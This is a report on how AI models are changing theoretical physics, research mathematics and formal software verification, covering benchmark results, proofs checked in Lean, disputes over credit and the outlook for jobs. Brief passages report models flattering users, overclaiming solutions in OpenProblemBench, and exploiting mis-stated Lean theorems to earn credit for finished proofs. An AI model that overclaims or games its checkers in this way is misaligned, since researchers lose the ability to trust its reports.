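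More than 90% of the computing bill went on running the language model and the rest on the calculation itself. Von Hippel estimated that the job took about ten times as much computing as it would have if a person had written the code. That comparison leaves out the person's salary, which would probably exceed the whole bill if the work took an expert more than a week or two.

The nine-loop result fits the pattern of Raju's test, on a larger scale. People had developed the method over more than a decade, and the model applied it for several days without losing track.

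### How physicists use the models

Physicists were already handing long calculations to AI before this. In *vibe physics*, a March 2026 guest post for Anthropic, the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz describes guiding Claude Opus 4.5 through more than 110 drafts to a finished paper in two weeks instead of the usual year. He found the model tireless but sloppy, and eager to please, so checking its accuracy took expert knowledge.

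In October a Turkish physicist reported on X that Claude Opus 5.5 had recreated the core of his doctoral thesis in 10 hours. The original had taken him a year and 500 pages of calculation by hand. This is one person's account of one case, and the model may have been trained on the thesis or papers based on it. Repeating a calculation whose answer is known is also easier than doing it for the first time, when nobody knows whether the method will work.

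Several leading theorists also use these tools. Kagan-Kans reports that Edward Witten has credited Opus in recent papers, and that Juan Maldacena has acknowledged OpenAI's models in two papers this year. Maldacena uses them for calculations and literature searches, and said that more and more physicists find them helpful with calculations "that in the past were maybe too long". These physicists benefit partly by doing work they would otherwise never have started.

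Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin runs agents around the clock. He wrote one of the faulty solutions in Raju's test, and he now has Astra check his old papers for mistakes, one a day. He says that almost every time "it has something to say". That could mean anything from a misprint to a wrong conclusion, and Karch gave no count of how many comments were correct. He also gets his subscription free from OpenAI. Still, checking old papers is a good use of the models, because the author knows the calculation and can usually tell quickly whether an objection is right.

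## Choosing problems and judging theories in physics

In nearly all of these cases, a physicist chose the problem and judged whether the answer mattered. Jared Kaplan thinks AI may soon do both without a physicist. Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, worked with the theorist Nima Arkani-Hamed as a graduate student at Harvard and left physics in 2019. In January 2026 he said that AI had about a 50% chance of replacing most theoretical physicists within two or three years (Wolchover, 2026, *Is Particle Physics Dead, Dying, or Just Hard?*). He expected AI to write papers as good as those of Arkani-Hamed or Edward Witten, "pretty autonomously".

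Kaplan probably believes this, but he isn't neutral, because his company benefits if other people believe it and benefits more if it comes true. He also knows physics and AI better than most of his critics, and he changed careers because he expected AI to advance so fast.

### Two claims in one forecast

Kaplan gives a single probability for two events. AI has to write papers that good, and then somebody has to stop employing most theorists. If p is the chance of the first event, and r is the chance of the second once the first has happened, then

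chance of replacement = p × r

If r is 60%, p must be 83% for the result to be 50%. If r is below 50%, the forecast is too high even if the papers are certain to arrive.

The deadline falls between early 2028 and early 2029, so nobody can judge the forecast yet. Events since January support the claim about papers more than the claim about jobs. In the summer the Nobel laureate Giorgio Parisi and his colleague Francesco Zamponi solved a problem about jamming, the sudden change in which a fluid becomes rigid while staying disordered. According to Physics World's *AI model helps physics Nobel laureate out of a decade-old mathematical jam*, they had been stuck on it for ten years. Skuse (2026), in *Nobel Prize-winning physicist and team use Claude AI*, attributes the solution to help from Claude rather than to a radical new theory. The nine-loop calculation followed in September, and Anthropic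 announced answers to two open problems about black holes in November.

These are good papers by professional standards, but Kaplan's comparison was with people whose papers change what other physicists work on. In October Chandra and colleagues wrote that autonomous agents had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics, though they had in mathematics. The theorists who use these tools most heavily still have their jobs.

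### Who decides whether to replace a physicist

Matt von Hippel answered Kaplan in February 2026 with *The Timeline for Replacing Theorists Is Not Technological*, a post on his blog 4 gravitons. For the sake of argument, he grants that an AI system could reliably write papers that physicists found as exciting, clear and free of mistakes as Witten's. Even then, Witten, who is retired and has no salary to lose, would probably go on writing.

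Von Hippel argues that universities would not start firing people either, because they don't simply try to get the most research for their money. They keep separate budgets for staff and equipment, hire in areas that their current researchers find promising, and favour people who can win grants, which an AI system can't apply for. Physicists might hand most of their work to AI, but some subfields would do so eagerly while others banned it. Wealthy enthusiasts might pay for AI physicists, and would probably have them work on topics the enthusiasts had already heard of.

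This fits what has happened so far, but it protects professors more than anyone else. Postdoctoral researchers are often paid from a professor's grant. Where the grant's rules allow it, the professor can buy computing time instead of hiring a postdoc, and no dean has to approve a policy of replacing people. The rule that each grant must have a human holder is also weaker than it looks, because one physicist with a hundred agents could hold the grants that ten physicists hold now.

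Von Hippel expects people who already want to cut budgets to cite AI as a reason long before it performs at Witten's level, without caring much whether the estimates are sound. Theorists could therefore lose jobs before AI can do their work.

After the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) found the Higgs boson in 2012 but no other new particles, people began saying that particle physics was dead. Cari Cesarotti, a postdoctoral theorist at CERN, told Wolchover that hiring committees and students listened and went elsewhere, which she called a self-fulfilling prophecy. A widely repeated forecast that AI will make theorists obsolete by 2029 could put students off in the same way, whether or not it is right.

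Von Hippel makes a strong case that r is well below one over a three-year period, but a much weaker case for ten years, because universities can change their rules and a department that hires no new theorists shrinks as the old ones retire.

### Whether asking questions stays human

Physicists who accept that AI can calculate often say that people will still ask the questions. In *Is ‘vibe physics’ the future?*, Chua (2026) reports that two speakers disagreed about this at the American Physical Society's March 2026 meeting in Denver. Matthew Schwartz, the Harvard theorist who had supervised Claude through a paper, predicted that language models would surpass human intelligence within five years. He said the machines were growing about tenfold each year, and with their help physics could have 10,000 Einsteins a century instead of one. Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, speaking for himself,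 replied that asking questions is the essence of good physics and is so far "100% our domain". He argued that language models give the consensus answer to hard questions, whereas physicists do their best work when they depart from the consensus.

Neither argument is very strong as stated. Schwartz measured intelligence by the number of adjustable values in a model, which is a poor guide to what the model can do. Ginsberg's point applies to models that only imitate text, but a model that also practises against a checker is rewarded for correct answers whether or not anyone expected them. One of the open problems described below asked for a proof or refutation of a conjectured formula in knot theory. GPT-6 Astra refuted it, while two other models ran numerical checks and reached no conclusion. GPT-6 Astra's answer went against the conjecture, though the model did not come up with the question.

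The two men also disagreed less than the exchange suggests. Both predicted during the session that AI might learn to ask good questions within a decade. Schwartz accepts that it can't yet. In Quantum Zeitgeist's *Anthropic Demonstrates AI’s Capacity for Frontier Theoretical Physics*, he says that AI is not doing science from end to end and that the missing ingredient is taste. So they disagreed mostly about how much comfort physicists should take from AI's current limits.

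### The stages before the calculation

The fifty problems collected by Chandra and colleagues tested only the calculation stage of research, but the team also described how agents behave at some earlier stages.

*Choosing a question.* Physicists broadly agree on which problems are interesting. When the team asked agents for new problems, the agents dwelt on details that a person might find dull. This is hard to train away because nobody can say exactly what "interesting" means. Mario Krenn, a physicist who builds AI tools for research, asked more than a hundred research group leaders in Germany's Max Planck Society to rate AI-generated ideas. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, say that the project now has over 4,000 rated ideas, but it is still unclear what makes one interesting. Psychologists offer a partial definition, in which an interesting idea must be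 new and complex but also seem possible to understand. By that definition, people would give a low rating to a superb machine-generated question that was far beyond human understanding.

A good researcher who gets stuck on a problem finds a related one that is easier and just as interesting. Chandra and colleagues have found that current agents are bad at this. This may be partly because a model trained against an answer key gets no credit for a good answer to a different question. Agents are better at changing methods. One task in *OpenProblemBench* concerned Linus Pauling's estimate of how many ways the atoms in ice can arrange themselves, extended to abstract networks. The task was to show that the estimate's error vanishes as each point gets more links, however large the network is. Astra kept to this question but tried several approaches, noted which ones covered only special cases,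 and finally found a bound that didn't depend on the network's size.

Chandra and colleagues call building a theory the main aim of the field, but their test did not require it. The closest problem was to recover an equation from its curve, which no agent solved.

*Physics Is Different* (Smidt, 2026) points out that standards of evidence differ between branches of physics. Particle physicists usually claim a discovery only when chance alone would produce so strong a signal about once in 3.5 million tries. Theorists who study quantum gravity have no such threshold and weigh consistency, elegance and links to known results. Experimenters already use machine learning to find unusual events. *AI's black box problem* (Malone) describes programs that learn what ordinary collisions look like and flag the rest. The ATLAS collaboration at the LHC reported such a search in 2024 and found nothing significant.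 People still chose the threshold and interpreted the result.

The remarks by Chandra and colleagues are impressions drawn from their own experience and conversations. They say they can't put numbers on their observations, that other researchers may have had different experiences, and that they are not predicting how AI will develop. Their impression that agents have a weak sense of what is interesting agrees with the results of *TASTE*, the test of AI safety proposals, but neither source measures how good physicists themselves are at picking problems.

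### Open problems with a definite answer

Some open problems in physics are mathematical questions about an existing theory. Their answers can be checked without experiments, so AI should be able to solve them earlier than other problems.

*OpenProblemBench* collects 46 unsolved problems from mathematics and 36 from theoretical physics. Each comes with its background, earlier progress and a statement of what a solution must achieve, so the question is again chosen before the model starts. Seven models had up to 12 hours per problem without internet access. Astra averaged 14%, but its results differed greatly between the subjects. One of the four AI judges accepted eight of its 36 physics solutions and only one of its 46 in mathematics. The mathematics list includes famous conjectures such as Goldbach's, from 1742, whereas many of the physics problems require the next step in a known construction,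 so the difference doesn't mean that physics is easier.

All four judges accepted eight of Astra's solutions, but only some accepted another seven. They also looked for overclaiming, such as treating a check of many cases as a proof for all of them. They found it in at most 10% of Astra's submissions, but in 30% to 93% of GLM-5.3-Flash's, depending on the judge. Physicists who ask weaker models about open problems should therefore expect false claims of a solution fairly often.

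Who deserves the credit can be just as contested. In February 2026 physicists working with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 published a formula for how gluons, the particles that bind quarks together, scatter in one special arrangement. Anthropic (2026), a competitor of OpenAI, argued that people had identified the problem and the arrangement, building on earlier work by Witten and others. It credited the model with simplifying the expressions and guessing the general formula. That still seems a useful contribution. People and the model divided the work as in Raju's test, except that nobody knew the answer beforehand.

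Yang–Mills theory is also the subject of a Millennium Prize problem, which asks for a proof that the quantum version of the theory exists and that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. Physicists already believe both, because experiments and computer simulations support them, so a full proof would matter more to mathematics than to physics. A partial result is much harder to value, because someone has to judge whether a proof in a simplified setting, such as fewer dimensions, helps solve the full problem.

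### The two black-hole problems

Anthropic's *Claude solves two open problems in the physics of black holes* (2026) credits Claude Fable 5.2 with the solutions. Both problems are mathematical in this sense. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, names them as the Hawking–Page transition at weak coupling and the spinless modular bootstrap.

In 1983 Hawking and Don Page studied hot radiation in a model universe that acts like a closed box. Above a certain temperature, a black hole becomes the favoured state, a change now called the Hawking–Page transition. Physicists can describe the same change in a theory without gravity, where it resembles ice melting and is called deconfinement. *Thermal Giant Graviton Expansion* (2026) summarises what they know about two extremes of that theory. When its particles interact strongly, deconfinement is the Hawking–Page transition, and when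 they don't interact at all, it happens at a temperature that theorists can calculate exactly. The open question was what happens when the interaction is weak but not zero.

A 2003 study had reduced this to the sign of one number. Near the transition, the free energy, which nature minimises, behaves roughly like

F(u) = a × u² + b × u⁴

Here u measures how far the system has deconfined, and a falls as the temperature rises. If b is positive, u stays at zero until a reaches zero and then grows smoothly, and a second smooth transition follows. If b is negative, the second term lowers the energy at larger u. A state with a larger u becomes favourable while a is still above zero, so the system jumps to it in a single abrupt transition.

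The hard part was calculating b. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Credits Claude Fable 5.2 for Weak-Coupling Physics Result* (2026) traces the answer to a preprint dated 7 November, which gives b = −0.00148 λ², where λ is the strength of the interaction. Because b is negative, the change is abrupt, as it is when the interaction is strong. The preprint attributes the calculation only to an internal Claude research model. Anthropic names Fable 5.2, which may be the same system under its public name.

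A physicist checked several known cases, and a second Claude calculation using a different method gave the same result. This is good evidence, though weaker than Lance Dixon's independent check of the nine-loop result. *OpenProblemBench* warns that checks by the same system can repeat its errors, citing a case in which the model Kimi-K3 wrote a program for one problem and a second program to test it, and both contained the same mistaken convention.

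The other problem concerns two-dimensional quantum theories that look the same at every scale. When such a theory is defined on the surface of a doughnut, its predictions can't depend on which way round the doughnut a physicist calls time, and this strictly limits which energy levels the theory can have. In the modular bootstrap, physicists use this condition to work out how large the gap between the lowest two levels can be. Some of these theories are equivalent to gravity in three dimensions, where a very large gap would mean a universe containing almost nothing except black holes. The spinless version of the bootstrap uses the energies and ignores how fast each state spins.

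*The Spectral Edge at Large Central Charge and Black Hole Statistics* (2026) calls the modular bootstrap "a paragon of well-definedness", but questions whether its traditional question is the best one. It asks instead how large the gap can be in theories whose energy levels also fluctuate in a non-trivial way. Within about a month, a machine answered a version of the old question and people proposed replacing it.

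In a June talk, the physicist Jesse Thaler recommended deliberately recasting hard problems as well-defined optimisation problems, which give a computer something to maximise (Thaler 2026, *Descending into the Modular Bootstrap*). Using AI tools, he and his colleagues found signs that theories with small central charge (roughly, few ingredients) can't have large gaps. He calls the obstruction "apparent", which is sensible because failing to find such theories doesn't prove that none exist.

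### Why quantum gravity has no referee

Quantum gravity is the search for a theory that covers both Einstein's account of gravity and the quantum behaviour of particles. It is the most famous open problem in fundamental physics, and neither experiment nor proof can easily settle which theory is right.

Any acceptable theory has to reproduce existing measurements, so candidate theories agree wherever current instruments can test them. They should differ at extremely high energies. Wolchover notes that new particles could be up to a million billion times heavier than anything the LHC can produce directly. CERN's proposed successor, in a 91-kilometre tunnel, would reach about seven times the LHC's energy, and only near the end of the century. On a logarithmic scale, that is about a twentieth of the way to the heaviest of those possible particles. A theory that predicts a new particle can also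 survive a failed search, because its supporters can often suppose that the particle is heavier.

The cost of experiments makes this worse. *Why the foundations of physics have not progressed for 40 years* describes a cycle in which costly experiments lead to few discoveries, so the technology that would make experiments cheaper never arrives. Engineering can't replace these experiments either. In a comment under his post, von Hippel points out that transistors confirm quantum mechanics every day and GPS satellites confirm general relativity, while a deeper theory would matter only to people handling enormous energies or planning journeys across vast distances.

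A developer can't train a model on quantum gravity by marking its theories right or wrong, because nobody knows which are right. A model trained on the opinions of leading physicists instead would learn the consensus, as Ginsberg fears. AI can still test whether a theory is consistent, and it might one day show whether the infinities in N = 8 supergravity, Hawking's favourite in 1980, all cancel. But a theory can be consistent and still not describe this universe, so showing that they cancel would leave N = 8 a candidate without confirming it.

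One route around the missing experiments is for a theory to explain numbers that physicists have already measured. The Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and of every force except gravity, contains roughly twenty constants that theorists have to take from experiment. A theory that predicted them all would be very convincing, and AI could examine far more candidates than people can. However, searching more candidates also produces more coincidences. If a system tries N theories that each give an essentially random value for a constant, and it accepts a match to k digits, then

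expected number of lucky matches = N × 10^(−k)

Of a million theories, about 1,000 would match a constant to three digits by luck. Reducing the expected number of lucky matches to 0.001 requires matching nine digits, for example three constants to three digits each. Even that test is too lenient in practice, because the constants are in every model's training data and a system could build the right values into a theory without anyone noticing.

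Experiments may still provide evidence. Physicists are looking for variations in the constants of nature in the decay of thorium-229, and for axions, very light particles that might make up dark matter. A surprise in either search would rule out many candidate theories at once. AI could then be extremely useful for quickly working out what each surviving theory implies. Until then, using AI to produce theories faster would mainly add to the number that nobody can test.

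### Answers that nobody understands

Physicists disagree about whether their subject would be finished if the test problem went away and an AI system produced a theory whose predictions all came true but which no person could understand.

Some physicists would be largely satisfied. David Sutherland, a theorist at the University of Glasgow, told Malone that reproducible results matter more than being able to interpret a model's inner workings. Admir Greljo of the University of Basel said people could repeat an autonomous system's calculations and test its predictions, and that he saw no fundamental reason such systems couldn't exist. On this view, physicists already rely on instruments and software that few of them fully understand.

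Krenn and Champion disagree, saying that scientists would not be satisfied with an oracle that correctly predicted every experiment in particle physics, because they would want to know how it made its predictions. They adopt a test of understanding from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks. Under this test, scientists understand something if they have a theory whose typical consequences they can recognise without doing the exact calculation.

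AI's recent results in physics do fairly well on this test. Anyone who has followed the argument about the sign of b knows that a negative value means an abrupt transition, even if they can't calculate b. Nobody will ever read the nine-loop answer in full, but physicists understand the rules that determine it. So far, people have mostly supplied the theory, and AI has done the hard part of the calculation. It would be worrying if AI supplied the theory as well.

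Schwartz thinks that case may be unavoidable. At the Denver meeting he said that a theory of everything could be as far beyond people as chess is beyond cats. But physicists, unlike cats, can learn from explanations. Krenn's research shows that this takes work. His programs design quantum-optics experiments that no physicist had thought of, and he and his colleagues usually needed weeks to understand why a design worked. In 2021 they introduced Theseus, which expresses each design as a simplified diagram. They could then usually grasp the idea at once and apply it to other experiments. An AI system built to produce explanations may therefore leave people with much more understanding than one built only to produce answers.

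Some physicists also value the pursuit itself. In *The Invariants of Physics Research*, Georgescu (2026) counts free play, deep craft, social interaction and question seeking as the lasting elements of physics research, and argues that seeking understanding matters as much as the result. Governments may not want to pay for research on those grounds. Von Hippel likes intellectual revolutions, but remarks in another comment under his post that there are much cheaper ways to make people feel enlightened.

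Understanding does not require many researchers, either. Nichol Furey, a mathematical physicist in Berlin, told Malone that human authors in her field often write too opaquely, while AI systems write with their readers in mind. If AI also became better than people at teaching, understanding could remain the goal of physics with far fewer physicists employed.

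## Mathematics and software, where answers can be checked by machine

Mathematicians also tend to describe understanding as the point of their subject, and AI is testing that idea sooner in mathematics than in physics. A proof is enough to settle a mathematical question, and a computer can check it, whereas there may never be a decisive experiment to test a theory of quantum gravity.

### How Lean checks a proof

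A *proof assistant* is a program that checks proofs written in a precise artificial language. Many mathematicians now use one called Lean. The writer, who may be a person or an AI model, enters a statement and then a series of steps, and after each step Lean displays the facts available so far and the goal that remains. Here is a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, where "even" means equal to some whole number added to itself:

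| Step | Facts available | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Start | m and n are even | m + n is even |
| Call half of m "a" | m = a + a | m + n is even |
| Call half of n "b" | n = b + b | m + n is even |
| Offer a + b as half of m + n | As before | m + n = (a + b) + (a + b) |
| Run the built-in arithmetic procedure | As before | None left |

If the writer gives a + 2b instead, the arithmetic step fails, and Lean reports the equation it could not prove. Once no goal is left, Lean writes out every inference and passes the result to its *kernel*, a small program that applies a fixed set of logical rules. Bugs in the tools that help people write proofs therefore pose little risk, because the kernel rechecks whatever the tools produce. Several people have written kernels independently, so an invalid proof is unlikely to pass all of them.

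Proof assistants long predate language models. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used computer calculation in 1976 to prove that four colours are enough for any map. Georges Gonthier's version, checked in full by a proof assistant, followed in 2005. It ran to about 60,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), and few mathematicians were willing to write proofs that long.

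AI models can sustain this work, and the kernel suits them unusually well. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it hardly matters if a model invents nonsense, because the checker rejects it and the model tries again. Almost no wrong answers get through such a checker. Suppose that only one attempt in a million is right. For 99% of the accepted proofs to be right, the checker could pass no more than about one bad proof in 100 million, which is realistic for a kernel but not for a human grader. Lean also checks each step, so the model gets feedback on which line of a long proof failed, not just that the proof failed.

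Developers need not run out of exercises either, since a computer can generate new statements to prove. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), drafted by a working group of mathematicians and other scholars, calls this "an effectively unlimited source of feedback". This feedback doesn't show whether a theorem is interesting, and it applies to the statement as written in Lean, which may not be what the writer meant. For example, Lean's ordinary whole numbers have no negatives, so 0 − 1 comes out as 0, and the claim that n − 1 is always less than n is false when n is zero. A similar slip can turn a hard problem into a trivial one, and a model rewarded for finished proofs will exploit it.

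### Three famous problems in eleven weeks

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. In their solution, a smooth outside force sets a still fluid moving, and a shrinking, lengthening vortex speeds up without limit in a finite time, although the fluid's energy stays finite. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first ones started. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean.

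OpenAI's staff chose the problem and told some groups to prove that the equations always behave well and others to prove the opposite. Nearly 100 agents then solved the related problem for fluids without friction (the Euler equations) in about 50 hours, which persuaded the staff to move agents from other problems to this one. They also had an AI tool collect each group's best ideas and pass them to the others.

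Credit for the idea is in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked for about a year on an approach devised by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Scientific American reports that by mid-August they had used it to make the Euler equations blow up. Live Science reported in September that Buckmaster thinks OpenAI adopted the method after hearing of this unpublished work. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of it, but cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. It acknowledges that the pair were first to solve their version of the Euler problem.

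Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports OpenAI's figure for the cost of the proof as "millions of dollars". The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the text generated across all the problems OpenAI tried would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At the same rate, the Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million, enough to pay a mathematician $150,000 a year for 43 years. That is a low price for solving a problem that had been open for about 90 years, but far more than a normal grant.

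In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which limits how sharply waves can focus. The conjecture implies several other central conjectures, including the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room a needle needs to turn around. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) dates the proof to 18 October and its Lean version to the next day. Christopher Sogge posed the problem in 1991. Mathematicians had since worked out how these conjectures are connected and proved special cases, including the two-dimensional case, which Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang settled in 2020.

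Then, on 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. If π(x) is the number of primes up to x, and Li(x) is the standard estimate of that number, the hypothesis is equivalent to

|π(x) − Li(x)| ≤ C × √x × log x

for some constant C. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the estimate is too high by only about 130. The proof guarantees that the error stays this well behaved for ever.

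People mattered more here than in OpenAI's results. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) relays Alpöge's account of steering the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and of Claude's crucial suggestion late on. This is one participant's memory, but Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* also concludes that the result seems to have needed an expert guide.

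The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that certain points, called zeros, all lie on one line. In August an unreleased version of Claude tried to prove it and failed, though Anthropic reported that Claude had raised the share of zeros known to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged the hypothesis no closer to a solution than a week before. That was a fair reading of the evidence, but the proof arrived about three months later, sooner than almost everyone expected. Williams (2026), *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that on the same day as the proof, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's.

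### A proof that people cannot yet read

Alpöge released the Riemann proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, with no conventional paper. Williams thinks that is probably more Lean than people have ever written. Within a day, the number theorist Michael Rubinstein had run all 175,187 files through Lean's kernel, and a second, independently written kernel had accepted everything the main theorems depend on. Rubinstein (2026) also confirms in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. A sceptic therefore only has to read the five theorems at the end and decide whether they express the right claims. Two kernels could in principle share a flaw, but six kernels accepted a version of about 76,000 lines that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted five days later.

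Knowing that a proof is right has usually meant that somebody understood it, but that is not the case for the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) maps the argument in detail. The hard part shows that a certain weighted sum over primes stays below roughly the square root of x throughout long stretches of numbers. A more familiar part shows that this would be impossible if any nontrivial zero of the zeta function lay off the critical line. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with three AI systems, reduces the hard part to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation of the rest but does not derive the key bound. An expert who had read Alpöge's own outline told Quanta Magazine that "the only reason to take this seriously is the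 Lean formalization".

### What mathematicians say is left to them

Three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but object that AI companies use these problems as a benchmark, whereas mathematicians treat solving them as a tool and a proxy for their real aim, understanding. A problem becomes famous because people expect to need new ideas to solve it. Once it is solved, mathematicians spend years simplifying those ideas until students can learn them, according to 第一财经's summary of the text, *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026). The medallists think that AI-generated ideas will need the same treatment, and that rushing out true-or-false verdicts could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop.

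More than 7,000 people had signed within a week. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agreed in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that understanding is what matters, but he expects the objections to become less convincing over time. What mathematicians accept as understanding has changed before, and no individual has fully understood the proof that classifies the finite simple groups, which runs to thousands of pages. Nguyen expects whole communities to interpret AI's proofs in the same way. He and the medallists therefore predict much the same work for people but disagree about whether that is a loss.

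The Leiden Declaration, published in June with the support of the International Mathematical Union, focuses more on responsibility. It asks mathematicians to disclose their use of AI and to assign credit and blame only to humans. AI companies differ in how they handle authorship. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI signs its mathematics papers as a company, Anthropic lists Claude as the author, and Google DeepMind still names its researchers.

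About half of new mathematics papers now disclose some contribution from AI. Johannes Schmitt, who helped write the declaration, told the magazine that some people hide their use of AI, so the true share is probably higher. A disclosure may cover anything from polished English to the main theorem, so the figure shows how widely mathematicians use AI but gives little indication of how much of the thinking it does.

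### Whether understanding will keep people employed

Mathematicians already tell funders that their work will increase understanding. A mathematician writing in Boston Review found the word "understand" in the abstracts of nine out of ten of one department's proposals to the US National Science Foundation. Until now, funders have not had to choose between understanding and theorems, because the same people supplied both. If AI supplies theorems for less money, funders will have to choose, and they may prefer theorems, which are much easier to count.

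AI may also get good at explaining. Claude helped to cut the Riemann proof to less than a hundredth of its length in five days, and AI systems helped Rubinstein write the guide. The guide is still incomplete, so explaining lags behind proving, but two weeks is too short a time to call this a barrier. Readers take longer to judge an explanation than a kernel takes to check a proof, but they can often tell within an hour whether an argument has become clear.

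Even if people remain better at it, that doesn't determine how many jobs there will be. One good explanation of a proof serves every reader, so a hundred times as many theorems would not require a hundred times as many people to explain them. Teaching protects mathematicians' jobs better, since universities need teachers in proportion to students, whatever happens to research. András Juhász of Oxford admits he fears for his job, but argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that recent statements often confuse that fear with the purpose of mathematics. This seems right. Understanding is a good reason for people to keep doing mathematics, but a much weaker reason to expect that as many will be paid to do research.

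In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, the mathematician Qi Guo (2026) proposes that evaluators give no credit for work that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. They would still credit choosing the problem, creating concepts, making a decisive observation and taking responsibility. By that measure, a mathematician's contribution shrinks with each new model, except for responsibility, which the Leiden rules do not allow anyone to hand to a machine.

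### Proofs about software

A program is as precise as an equation, so people can prove theorems about it too. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. According to Kleppmann, the proof for its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and ran to about 200,000 lines. That is roughly half a working day per line of code, which hardly anyone could pay for.

In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it found along the way. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) sets this beside seL4, but the two are not like for like. The seL4 proof shows that the program does what its full specification requires. One of the new proofs, for a library used with RISC-V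 chips, shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Each qualification leaves something open:

| What the proof covers | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|
| Inputs up to a set size | A bug that appears only with longer inputs |
| Programs that do one thing at a time | Two parts of a program interfering with each other |
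| Memory errors | Wrong answers, or secrets revealed without a crash |
| Test programs built from the library | Other programs that use the library in ways the tests don't |

This is still much more than ordinary testing can offer. A 32-byte input has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, which is too many to test, but a proof covers them all. Memory errors are also a common way for attackers to take over a computer.

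The deeper limit is the specification, the precise statement of what the program should do. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and the proof checker will accept that program. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Real specifications, such as rules for who may read a patient's file, are much harder to get right, and the proof checker cannot verify that they match what the customer wanted. Kleppmann expects the difficulty to shift to writing specifications, but notes that this is far quicker than writing the proof by hand.

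Suppose, with invented numbers, that the specification used to take 5% of the experts' time on a project and the proof 95%. If the proof no longer takes any expert time, the same number of experts will stay busy only if people order twenty times as many projects. That is quite plausible for software verification, because almost nobody has bought it until now. It is less plausible for research mathematics, where customers are not waiting for cheaper theorems. Ordinary programming lies somewhere between, and the first signs there should appear in job postings for junior staff.

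### Looking after what everyone shares

When proofs become easier to produce, there is also more to maintain. Lean users rely on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and proved theorems. It already contained the statement of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge's proof had to match, which is one reason checkers could confirm the proof so quickly. Somebody has to keep such a library consistent, remove duplicates and decide which definition of a concept everyone will use. A poor definition makes every later proof that uses it more awkward, and no checker reports it as an error.

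Papers need similar care. Torres (2026) records in *No. 031* that OpenAI released hundreds of them on 6 October, and that within weeks Tao had announced a community project to fix their missing citations and unclear arguments. In software, a proof applies to one version of a program, so each change requires a new proof. AI can probably take over much of the repair work, as when Claude helped shorten the Riemann proof, but it has less to guide it in deciding which definitions or results deserve a permanent place.

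This part of the work is growing, but few people have ever earned a salary from it. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes software engineers volunteering a few spare hours at the weekend to prove pieces of the prime number theorem. Donors have begun to fund some of the work. Renaissance Philanthropy announced $10 million for Lean and Mathlib from the financier Alex Gerko. The Simons Foundation has also started a $15 million programme to help mathematicians adapt, and Torres notes that Anthropic and OpenAI are among its funders.

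## Laboratory science and medicine, where work needs instruments and responsibility

A computer can check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by logic alone within a day, but somebody has to run an experiment to confirm that a virus uses an enzyme in a certain way, or examine the patient to confirm that a shadow on a scan is a tumour.

Three barriers remain even when AI reasons well. Cells grow and patients recover at their own speed. Somebody has to handle the samples and keep the instruments working, and such manual skills are hard to automate (Moravec's paradox). In medicine, the law also usually requires a licensed person to answer for the result. These barriers could fall at very different times. A legislature could rewrite a licensing rule within a year, and robots are improving gradually, but greater intelligence cannot shorten a five-year follow-up of patients.

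### What AlphaFold predicts

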